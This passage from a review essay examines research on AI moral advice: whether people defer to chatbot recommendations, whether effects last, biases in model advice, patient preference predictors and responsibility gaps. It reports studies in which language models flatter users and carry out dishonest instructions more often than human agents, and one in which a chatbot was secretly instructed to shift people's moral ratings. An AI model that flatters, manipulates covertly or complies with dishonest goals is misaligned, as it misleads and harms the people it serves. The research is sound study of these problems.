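Study 3 also had no group that answered twice without receiving advice, so part of the 7-point change could have come from answering a second time. Answering again is unlikely to explain the whole change, because altruistic advice on the same two dilemmas moved people in the opposite direction in Study 2. It does not explain the 14-point difference between the group given no reasons and the group given absurd reasons, since both answered twice.

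"Deference" is therefore a reasonable interpretation, but the experiments don't establish it. They do show that a plausible recommendation can change people's answers without a supporting argument. Landes and colleagues also use the term in a fairly weak sense: a person defers if she gives the adviser's opinion considerable weight alongside other evidence. Someone who moves her answer 7 points on a 100-point scale is still relying partly on her own judgment.

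### When the recommendation itself looks wrong

Reasons did matter in an experiment where the recommendations went against common opinion. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's studies, in which people agreed with a group that was plainly wrong. The 165 participants, in Russia, answered 18 dilemmas related to the trolley problem. A control group answered without outside influence. On 12 of the dilemmas, everyone else first heard an answer meant to contradict what people normally think.

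Some participants were on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer. Others believed they were answering alongside an AI system, though the researchers were playing recordings in a robotic voice. The supposed AI gave either only an answer or an answer with a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

On the researchers' index, a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave answers without reasons. The AI that gave reasons and the human majority did not differ significantly in influence, but both had clearly more influence than the AI that gave none.

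Some of the conformity to the human group was only public. With the group, 56% of the answers participants gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down privately, compared with 3% for the AI that gave reasons and 1% for the AI that didn't. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons changes what people think, while a group often changes only what they say. The comparison supports the claim about groups better than the claim about AI, because people whom the AI never persuaded would also give the same answer in public and in private.

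The index is hard to interpret too. Venerina and colleagues calculated it from the control group's answers and counted closeness to those answers as conformity, even though they had designed the staged answers to contradict the control group. Each condition also had only about 40 people, so the result needs repeating with a simpler measure, such as the share of private answers that matched the AI's.

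If the result holds up, it need not conflict with the other studies. Selling a laptop for more money is a mildly selfish choice that many people would consider anyway, so a recommendation to do it may seem good enough without reasons. A recommendation that most people find wrong may not, unless an argument makes it seem carefully thought out. In interviews, participants who heard only answers tended to attribute disagreements to the machine's incomplete training, while those who heard reasons often described it as knowledgeable about ethics. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying both the reasons and how acceptable the recommendation is.

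Wolff's Study 1 also suggests that some moral advice is easier to accept. Its 1,168 participants, mostly students, considered cases adapted from earlier research. Some received no advice, and the others received either utilitarian advice or deontological advice, which is based on moral rules such as a ban on killing. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but half of those who received it believed it came from a human expert.

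Rule-based advice raised the odds of choosing the rule-based option by 75% when people thought it came from AI and by 78% when they thought it came from a human. For a typical person and dilemma, the probability of choosing that option rose from about 42% to 56%. Utilitarian advice from either source had no detectable effect. In the 12-country study, people also moved more towards the AI's advice when it was rule-based.

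In Wolff's study, participants' decisions matched the advice about 55% of the time. This is only slightly more than the roughly 50% expected from someone who ignored the advice, because the option it favoured was chosen at random. The 55% is an average across rule-based advice, which influenced decisions, and utilitarian advice, which did not. Two of the eight cases in the final analysis had no moral content, such as a choice between a train and a bus, so the figures do not measure only moral influence.

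People sometimes accept advice to break conventional morality. In a study by Krügel and colleagues, advice reversed the majority's verdict on pushing a stranger off a bridge, which most people condemn. People also hold some decisions more firmly than others. In Wolff's Study 4, participants made a decision, received advice and then decided again. Opposing advice led many to change their minds, especially those who had first chosen the utilitarian option in a dilemma about sacrificing someone. Ikeda found that decisions based on negative emotions were particularly hard to influence. The strength of a person's initial reaction may therefore matter more than whether the advice is conventional.

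### Two weeks later

These experiments mostly measured judgments within minutes of the advice. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects they found would fade, because people who hardly consider the reasons for a view may not hold it for long. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* and reported effects that lasted two weeks.

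The researchers analysed the answers of 53 young adults in Hong Kong, who rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to shift the rating without revealing this aim. In the other four, it chatted about harmless subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Of the 53 participants, 47 rated the acts a third time 14 to 16 days later.

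The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot argued for one or the other at random.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 of the 47 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed in the rounds with harmless conversation. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

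Regression to the mean is a serious problem for this design. A rating partly reflects a person's settled view and partly chance, such as her mood or which detail she noticed. Unusually high ratings have, on average, been raised by chance. When the person rates the same act again, chance is unlikely to raise her rating as much, so the average of these ratings falls even if nobody has tried to persuade her. Unusually low ratings rise for the same reason.

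Since the chatbot always argued against the first rating, it pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, as regression to the mean would. The average for the harmless conversations cannot show regression to the mean, because high ratings that would fall and low ratings that would rise cancel out. The same flaw affects the researchers' overall measure of persuasion, which counts every movement towards the middle as a success in the persuasion rounds but lets rises and falls offset each other in the harmless ones.

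Teng and colleagues recognised the problem and split the harmless rounds into those with first ratings above 5 and those below. This is the right comparison, and it supports an immediate effect. Ratings changed significantly more after persuasion than in the matching harmless rounds, both for leniency (p = 0.045) and for strictness (p = 0.008). However, the leniency result is only just significant, and the strictness comparison involved very few people.

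Teng and colleagues' check on the lasting effect is less convincing. It compares the second rating with the third, leaving out the first. In the two weeks between those ratings, ratings in the persuasion rounds held steady, while the high ratings in the harmless rounds fell significantly. They take this as evidence that persuasion lasted and was not just regression to the mean. But the same pattern could appear even if persuasion had no lasting effect. In the table below, the first row shows the real averages and the second shows invented ones.

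| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Harmless conversation, similar first rating | 7.5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |

In this example, persuasion produces an immediate difference that disappears within two weeks because the unpersuaded ratings drift down to the same level. To rule this out, Teng and colleagues would need to compare total change from the first rating to the third in matched rounds, but they do not report this comparison. A future study could avoid the problem by randomizing the direction of persuasion, as Landes and colleagues did in Study 2.

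The immediate effect may have come from the chatbot's persuasion or from spending five minutes thinking about a moral question. The study cannot separate the two because participants never discussed the act in the harmless rounds. People might moderate an extreme judgment after any discussion of the act, even one with a chatbot that took no side.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because they rated the persuasive and harmless chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. The ratings are indirect evidence at best, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a view and still like it. The effects on how much punishment participants thought people deserved were small and inconsistent, which suggests that the conversations changed particular ratings more than underlying values.

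Chatbots could still plausibly persuade people in a lasting way. Landes and colleagues cite research in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the effect had not changed significantly two months later. But those exchanges concerned facts, and a person who learns that a claim is false has a reason to keep rejecting it, whereas moral advice may not give people anything as definite to remember.

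### Hypothetical cases and short exchanges

In nearly all of these experiments, people judged imaginary cases and lost nothing if they judged badly. They hadn't asked for the advice, and they usually read it just before answering. Some may have followed it because ignoring it seemed uncooperative, or because they didn't much care how an imaginary case turned out. People making a real decision might resist the advice more, since they know the details and have to live with the result.

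Advice could also have more influence in ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot for help is often undecided, and the answer can refer to her own situation. Landes and colleagues expect longer conversations to persuade people more than fixed text does. Their studies used advice from GPT-4o, and the first experiment by Krügel and colleagues used advice from the original ChatGPT. Both models are far behind current ones. On the other hand, a user can ask for the opposite argument or reword the question until she gets the answer she wants, while participants in the experiments could only read prepared advice.

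Landes and colleagues think people are particularly likely to defer when a case is complicated and its outcome uncertain, as in many dilemmas in medical ethics. Their studies did not test this, and the laptop dilemma is a poor substitute for deciding which of three patients gets the only intensive-care bed.

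## Do decisions get better?

Advice that changes someone's answer may make it better or worse. Doctors can check a prediction about survival by waiting to see what happens, but most moral decisions can't be checked this way. The three clinicians who disagree about the last bed would probably still disagree a year after one of the patients got it. Researchers therefore judge moral decisions by indirect measures, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

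### Five yardsticks

| Yardstick | What it asks | How a bad decision could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with considered values | Would the person stand by the decision after careful thought? | Her considered values may be selfish |
| Consistency | Does the answer stay the same when only the wording changes? | Someone can be consistently wrong |
| Noticing what matters | Did she pick out the morally relevant facts? | She may notice a fact and give it too little weight |
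| Honest conduct | Does she lie or cheat less? | A decision can be honest and still unfair |
| Agreement with experts | Would ethicists decide the same way? | Experts disagree, and may share a mistake |

Most studies apply these standards to the advice rather than the decisions, because advice is easier to collect. But good advice improves decisions only if people follow it more readily than bad advice, and the experiments on persuasion give little reason to assume that they do.

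### Advice that people rate highly

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared his answers with GPT-4o's. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Another team, including Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School, tested the older GPT-4 on dilemmas it had not seen before. University students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online found its advice about as valuable as Appiah's.

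These studies measure how good the advice seems to readers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people who quickly read a question and two answers may have trouble accepting a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought, and that their average verdict is no more reliable than his. This objection is weaker against the Terwiesch study because some of its judges were experts. But Terwiesch says it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's advice from its delivery. GPT-4 was also trained on many of Appiah's earlier columns, so it may have partly learned to sound like him.

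### When only the wording changes

Consistency is easier to test because nobody has to know the right answer. If two questions describe the same choice, an adviser that recommends different actions must be wrong at least once. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that used this idea. The researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and to 285 Americans.

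The models had two biases in the moral dilemmas. They favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, and they tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. The difference matters to someone wondering whether to report her employer's wrongdoing:

| Question | Adviser biased towards inaction | Adviser biased towards "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Should I report it? | No, so she stays silent | No, so she stays silent |
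| Should I stay silent? | Yes, so she stays silent | No, so she reports it |

An adviser biased only towards inaction is consistent, and a user might never notice the bias. If the adviser is biased only towards answering "no", its advice depends on how she phrases the question. The models had both biases, which persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas for a second study with 474 more people and when they used everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". People also often prefer inaction, but they showed no general preference for "no".

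In the last study, the researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. Chatbot training relies heavily on people's ratings of replies, and Maier concludes that such ratings are not enough to detect biases of this kind. A reader who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with, which is also true of the readers who preferred GPT-4o to Appiah.

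Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people on moral questions cannot be trusted. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones seem to be more consistent. That is an improvement by this measure, but a model could become more consistent by always recommending inaction. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often work well, so developers who remove one should justify that choice by its results.

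### Facts buried in a story

Test dilemmas usually come with the morally important facts already picked out, unlike real situations. A friend who describes a family quarrel may mention the weather, the seating plan and, in passing, that her brother has stopped taking his medication. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify the morally important facts themselves.

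The researchers gave 12 published dilemmas to six models and to members of the public. Each respondent had to list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, reach a judgment and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers. In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 new stories based on unpublished narratives, with morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones. Professional philosophers also answered these, and 586 people judged the answers.

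The table shows how often the judges would prefer a model's list of relevant features to the public's, calculated from the published Bradley-Terry coefficients. "No clear difference" means that the result was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published dilemmas | Facts buried in a story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
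| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal and suspect that ordinary tests overestimate models' moral competence. The models did worse mainly at spotting relevant features and weighing them. In the second experiment, they gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did, and Gemini was better at identifying what further information it needed.

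The drop is real but modest, and burying the facts may not be its only cause. The second experiment used different stories and respondents, and its judges were mostly British, whereas most judges in the first lived in the United States or Canada. The published dilemmas may also have been in the models' training data. A cleaner test would present the same new story in two versions, one with the facts highlighted and one with them buried.

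The human standard was also high, because for each story the researchers chose the best of several people's answers but used each model's first answer. A model that scored 50% therefore matched a good answer from the public, not an average one.

Another difficulty is that members of the public judged the answers, and they did not rate the philosophers' answers as better than the public's on any measure. Training in moral philosophy may not help people notice what matters, or untrained judges may not recognise when it has helped. On average, 72% to 73% of judges agreed on which of two answers was better, but with eight to twelve judges per pair, choosing at random would give an average majority of a little over 60%.

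All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, especially for choosing a model to advise clinicians, because patients' records are full of irrelevant detail.

### Cheating and flattery

Researchers can check a person's honesty if they know what the person saw. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025, Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them. About three-quarters of those who gave it explicit rules were honest, compared with no more than about one in six of those who only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

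People who set a goal could profit from a lie without asking for one. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, the language models also carried out fully dishonest ones much more often than human assistants did. Task-specific warnings reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

In these experiments the machine acted on the person's behalf, so they are not direct evidence about advice. But something similar could happen when a machine only advises. A manager who asks a hiring tool for "the strongest team for our culture" may get a discriminatory shortlist she would have been ashamed to request. She still has the final say, but the vague goal makes it easier for her to approve the list without looking closely.

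An adviser can also make people behave worse by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2025 paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering replies left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more. This is a serious problem for any study that uses ratings to measure the quality of moral advice. It also means that developers would lose popularity by making their models less flattering.

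### Students with AI classmates

Some researchers have looked at whether using a tool improves the people who use it. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, built a system for teaching ethics to science and engineering students. Groups of three students played the designers of an imaginary smart contact lens that records what its wearer sees, and discussed it with three AI participants based on GPT-4o. One AI participant stressed care for people at the margins, another duties and principles, and the third practicality. A fourth AI agent kept time, assigned turns and summarised the discussion. Together, the students and AI participants identified who would be affected, wrote imaginary reviews of the lens, picked out problems and proposed solutions.

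The 45 students rated their own ethical sensitivity before and afterwards, using statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Their ratings rose sharply, both for awareness of ethical issues and for reasoning about consequences. But anyone who has just spent an hour discussing the consequences of a technology is likely to agree more with such statements. The researchers did not test whether the students noticed more in a new case or designed anything differently, and they did not follow them up later.

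There was also no comparison group. Seo and colleagues explain that removing the AI participants would change the size of the group, making any difference hard to interpret. That is true, but the comparison would still be useful, because if three students working through the same stages on their own improved just as much, a university would have little reason to add AI participants.

The discussions show how such a system might help. One student listed a "data manager" among the people affected without thinking much about it. A classmate thought the meaning was too obvious to ask about, but an AI participant asked anyway, and the student then explained that a data manager could misuse people's recordings. This was an improvement if decisions are judged by whether people notice what matters.

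However, students complained that the AI participants accepted nearly everything they said, which made the debate shallow. They rated their classmates higher for contribution, diversity of perspective and influence on their thinking. They still put 59 of their 74 questions (80%) to the AI participants, compared with the 60% expected if they had chosen among the other five members at random. Students said that questioning a machine felt less awkward than challenging a classmate. A tool like this might therefore help shy students speak but give them less practice at disagreeing with people, which they will need to do in real design teams.

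### Cadets and a robot adviser

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months, whereas most studies of moral advice involve a single short encounter. In command exercises, a talking robot helped 41 of the cadets and a human in the same role helped the other 21 by gathering intelligence, checking targets and analysing threats.

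Afterwards, the cadets considered an imaginary war in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. They had five options. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would kill about 6 million people, and sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers would kill about 4 million. The other three options were compromises. Each cadet chose an option, read the adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, and chose again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet made a final choice.

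After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, mostly towards fewer total deaths. Of those 30, 28 changed it again after the second recommendation. Some cadets objected to the robot as a source, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another called the human adviser "an idiot," but the robot and the human had similar influence overall.

About two-thirds of the cadets gave the same answer at the end as at the start. Nearly half of those who had changed their answer after the first recommendation finished with a different answer from their original one, and Tossell and colleagues interpret this as a lasting change that combined the advice with the cadets' own views. But almost everyone whose final answer differed from the original had become more protective of civilians, as the most recent recommendation suggested, so they may simply have been following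 the latest advice. To find out, the researchers would have had to give half the cadets the recommendations in the opposite order. They would also have needed a group that answered three times without advice, and cadets who had not spent three months with the adviser.

Whether the cadets decided better depends on the measure. They did badly on consistency, since many changed their answer twice without learning any new facts. But their final decisions may have fit their considered values well, because they heard a case for each side and most returned to their original view. Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisers present competing values together, which would at least prevent the order of the arguments from determining the outcome.

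### What would the patient have wanted?

Deciding for a patient who cannot decide comes closer to having a correct answer than other medical decisions do. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot make their own decisions when important ones are due, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). Someone else, usually a relative, must then decide as the patient would have. In principle there is a fact about what the patient would have chosen, so a "better" decision can mean one closer to that choice.

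Relatives often wrongly predict what treatment a patient would want. Researchers test this by asking a patient what he would want in an imaginary situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asking a relative to predict his answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other representatives. Funer and Hempeler cite a systematic review in which relatives misjudged the patient's wishes in about a third of cases. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. In one of those studies, relatives who had already discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate.

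In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to improve on this. It would work as follows:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, education, religion, health and values, and about which treatments they would want in various situations.
2. A statistical model learns which characteristics go with which treatment choices.
3. When a patient cannot decide, staff enter that patient's characteristics.
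4. The model estimates how likely the patient would be to want the treatment.

Rid and Wendler suggested that clinicians and relatives could use the estimate as one input to their discussion, as a default that relatives could reject, or as a stronger default that only a compelling reason could override. The estimate is descriptive, but it becomes prescriptive in either of the last two roles.

Developers also have to decide what the model should predict. A BMJ blog post by a team planning a resuscitation tool lists several possible targets, including the instructions on the patient's record, what the patient would have wanted, and what doctor and patient would have agreed after talking. Each target could favour a different decision. A model trained on past records might learn what doctors tended to write down and present it as the patient's wish.

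*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic data, another from information likely to be in medical records, and a third from richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

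This result is promising, but it is hard to know how much a patient would gain. If 70 people in 100 want resuscitation, a program that always answers "yes" is right 70% of the time without using any information about the patient. The program would also improve a partner's decisions only if it did not make the same mistakes as she does, for example about unusual patients, and she could tell when to trust it.

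### A model of one person

Many critics think a prediction based on other people's choices does not respect the patient, even if it is correct. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, blog posts, social media and medical records. Clinicians could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want.

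Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a model fails whether or not the patient wrote about the treatment in question. If she once wrote to her sister that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family would do better to read that message than to consult a model trained on it, because training discards the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, perhaps in her style, but based on patterns in other people's writing. A family under stress could easily mistake this for her own view. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the patient's writings and show the family relevant passages word for word, with their dates and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

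The argument is strongest when a patient has left one clear statement or none. Many patients probably fall in between. A man may have written hundreds of remarks about his independence, his faith and his dread of hospitals, none of which settles whether he would accept dialysis. A model might combine weak clues that a family could not weigh one by one. Marchegiani's search tool has a similar difficulty, since it must select the relevant remarks and sort them by the side they support. But the family can see the passages and disagree with the sorting, which makes errors easier to catch. Trying the search tool first also seems sensible because a wrong answer in a dead or dying person's voice could do particular harm.

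Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who are proponents of the personalised predictor, reply to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They accept that language models are sensitive to wording, but point out that people are too, and say that only experiments can settle which is more accurate. They had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype of their own. They also note that Starke and Jox, who had doubted that the personalised predictor could overcome its technical problems in the near future, later helped develop the Swiss one.

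Funer and Hempeler argue that even a very accurate prediction of a patient's wishes is second best to an advance directive, a document setting out the treatment she would accept. The directive records a decision she has made, while a prediction only estimates what she would have decided. They would therefore put at least as much effort into digital tools that help people think about and record their wishes while they can as into prediction. This is persuasive, though directives are often missing or too vague for the decision at hand. Changing wishes are also a problem for directives, relatives and programs alike. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences in unpredictable ways.

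METHAD, a prototype medical ethics program, advises on cases by applying the principles of respecting autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. Unlike some programs, it doesn't try to predict the patient's wishes. Its advice could be sound even if the patient would have chosen differently, so it makes more sense to judge it by whether it agrees with ethicists than by whether it matches the patient's choice.

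### What doctors think

In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) asked 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany about an imaginary preference predictor in their hospital's computer system. The doctors were wary of it but did not reject it, and they wanted its predictions to be explainable. Those who found ethically difficult situations stressful liked the idea slightly more.

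In their own words, 122 respondents mentioned faster decisions as an advantage and 88 mentioned greater objectivity. The most common worry, which 146 raised, was that decisions would become less human. Fifty-five feared that doctors, especially inexperienced ones, would rely on the program too much, and 46 feared wrong predictions. One respondent pointed out that healthy people often cannot imagine living with a disability, while many disabled people report a good quality of life and would want every available treatment. This is a strong objection to predictors trained on surveys of mostly healthy people, because a model that is accurate about the people surveyed could still be badly wrong about the patient.

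Some doctors also worried that an objective program would override a patient's right to choose irrationally. A preference predictor need not do this, since it should predict an irrational choice if the patient would have made one. The worry applies more to a program that recommends what is medically best.

The doctors thought more highly of human ethics consultants. About 82% worked in hospitals that offered such a service, and most of the others wanted one. One doctor valued these consultations because the team and the relatives stop to ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient wants it. With a faster prediction, they might not have that conversation.

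### Evidence from real decisions

No published trial has shown that a moral adviser or a preference predictor improves real decisions. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 studies in a related area, the use of machine learning to predict how patients would rate their own health or quality of life after an operation or other medical event. None of the studies examined whether the predictions had changed clinical practice, and only six checked whether the models were fair to different groups.

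Most of the models performed poorly to moderately. The median of their best results on a common measure was 0.77, which means that a typical model, given one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, would give the higher score to the patient who had it 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Balch and colleagues think that predicting how patients will feel about life after a treatment could show whether they would want the treatment. That may often be true, but a patient who refuses a treatment on religious grounds might refuse it even if he expected to recover completely.

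A trial of preference predictors would be difficult because doctors cannot ask an unconscious patient whether the prediction is right. Earp and colleagues point out that the illness may change even a patient who recovers, so she may not give the answer she would have given before. They suggest testing predictors on healthy people's answers to imaginary cases, and on people close to losing the ability to decide, if researchers record their wishes shortly beforehand. Funer and Hempeler mention relatives' regret about their decisions as another possible measure. Reducing regret would matter to the relatives, but a confident prediction could reassure them even if it was wrong.

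## Does a shared decision leave nobody responsible?

Even a tool that improves most decisions will sometimes contribute to a bad one. Some philosophers think this may create a responsibility gap, in which somebody ought to be responsible for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. They developed the argument for machines that act by themselves, and only part of it applies to machines that advise.

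### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary products. People know what a candle normally does, so they control it when they use it properly, and someone who burns down her house with one is responsible. If the candle does something else, such as explode, the manufacturer is responsible.

Matthias argued that this arrangement breaks down when machines learn. In one of his examples, an elevator system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. Some errors are unavoidable because such a system learns by trial and error.

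In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers could not control or predict that choice, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. It would also be unfair to punish the officer who sent the aircraft, because she did not control its choice either. But Sparrow thinks respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for each death in war, so he concludes using such weapons would be wrong.

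Together, the two arguments come to this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and can foresee what it might do.
2. The makers of a machine that learns or chooses for itself lack this control and foresight.
3. The people who use the machine lack them too.
4. The machine cannot be responsible.
5. Somebody ought to be responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.
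6. Therefore, there is some harm for which somebody ought to be responsible but nobody is.

Premise 5 distinguishes a responsibility gap from an accident. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost.

### When the machine only advises

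Premise 3 weakens more than the other premises when a person makes the final decision. A clinician who can overrule a ranking controls who gets the bed. She can choose whether to rely on the ranking, even though she may not control how good it is. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that a commander who cannot control the harm an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk of harm.

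Premise 2 is also weaker for many advisory tools. The makers of the program in the bed case set it to count only the next five years of life, rather than letting it learn what to count, and they could have foreseen that this would favour older patients.

Foresight is still a problem for the user. Matthias considers having an expert check every diagnosis made by a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, and take responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because the program is meant for places that have no expert, and says that nobody would need the machine if there were an expert for each one. That isn't true of decision-support tools, which hospitals give to experts because the tools are faster or notice more. But Matthias also argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack, and this does apply to advice. The more a tool can tell a clinician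 that she doesn't already know, the harder its advice is for her to check.

Sparrow also thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that a version of it would remain. A fighter pilot may rely on a display that marks other aircraft as friendly or enemy. If the display is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible, even though the display recommended nothing.

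A tool can also advise on some cases and effectively decide others. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes hiring systems in which a manager makes the final choice, but nobody looks at the applicants below a cut-off in the program's ranking. Suppose 400 people apply and the manager sees the top 20. She chooses among those 20, but the program alone has rejected the other 380. The original argument applies almost unchanged to those 380, except that somebody chose the cut-off and could have checked a sample of the rejected applications.

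### Susan's ranking

Zeiser argues that the main problem with advice is a lack of attributability rather than a lack of people to blame, because the decision may not express the value judgments of the person who made it.

His example is Susan, a recruiter who has one job to fill at a large company. If she read all the applications herself, she would aim for diversity and a balance of men and women, though she would sometimes put team spirit or specialist skills first. She would look for a good work ethic but be wary of workaholics. These judgments would make the decision hers. But she is short of time, so she uses a tool that ranks the applicants and recommends some of them. She has a good general idea of how it works, but doesn't know how it weighs experience against education and other skills, or how it accounts for diversity.

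This example, with invented applicants and figures, illustrates the effect. Suppose the tool gives experience a weight of 60% and the other two qualities in this table 20% each. Susan, if she thought about it, would give experience 20% and the others 40% each.

| | Experience | Specialist skills | Team spirit | Total, tool's weights | Total, Susan's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
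| Petra | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The tool recommends Omar. Susan could check every score and find no mistake. But if she hires Omar on the tool's recommendation, the decision will rest on the view that experience is three times as important as team spirit, which she has never believed. According to Zeiser, there is an attributability gap whenever a tool's values significantly affect a decision and the person making it has not endorsed them.

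Finding someone to blame would not close this gap. A manager can take the blame for an employee's decision without having made it. Susan could promise in advance to take the blame for anything the tool recommends, but the choice of Omar would still not reflect her values.

Zeiser goes further and says that even if Susan's values happen to match the tool's, the decision isn't fully hers unless she knows the tool's values. This seems too strict. He builds on the philosopher Robin Zheng's work on unconscious bias, which distinguishes people who would endorse their bias if they knew about it from people who wouldn't. By that test, Susan would own the decision if she would have accepted the tool's weights on seeing them. Knowing the weights matters more for answerability, because she can't defend a judgment to Petra without knowing what it was.

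### Three remedies

Zeiser's first remedy is to let users see the tool's values, so that they can endorse or reject them. Software that explains a program's output can help a little. It might show Susan that Petra would have ranked first with four more years of experience, but not why experience should count for so much. Zeiser therefore prefers tools that are simple enough to understand from the start. But seeing the weights would not help Susan much if she disagreed with them and could not change them.

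Another remedy is to let users adjust the values. Susan could set the weights herself or choose from a menu. Zeiser prefers this to a tool that predicts her preferences from her past behaviour, because she might not recognise the values it had inferred. But many of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys could not give precise weights. In a hospital, adjustable values could also make a patient's chance of a bed depend on which clinician was on duty, and the hospital might reasonably prefer a single set of values, even though nobody on the ward had chosen it.

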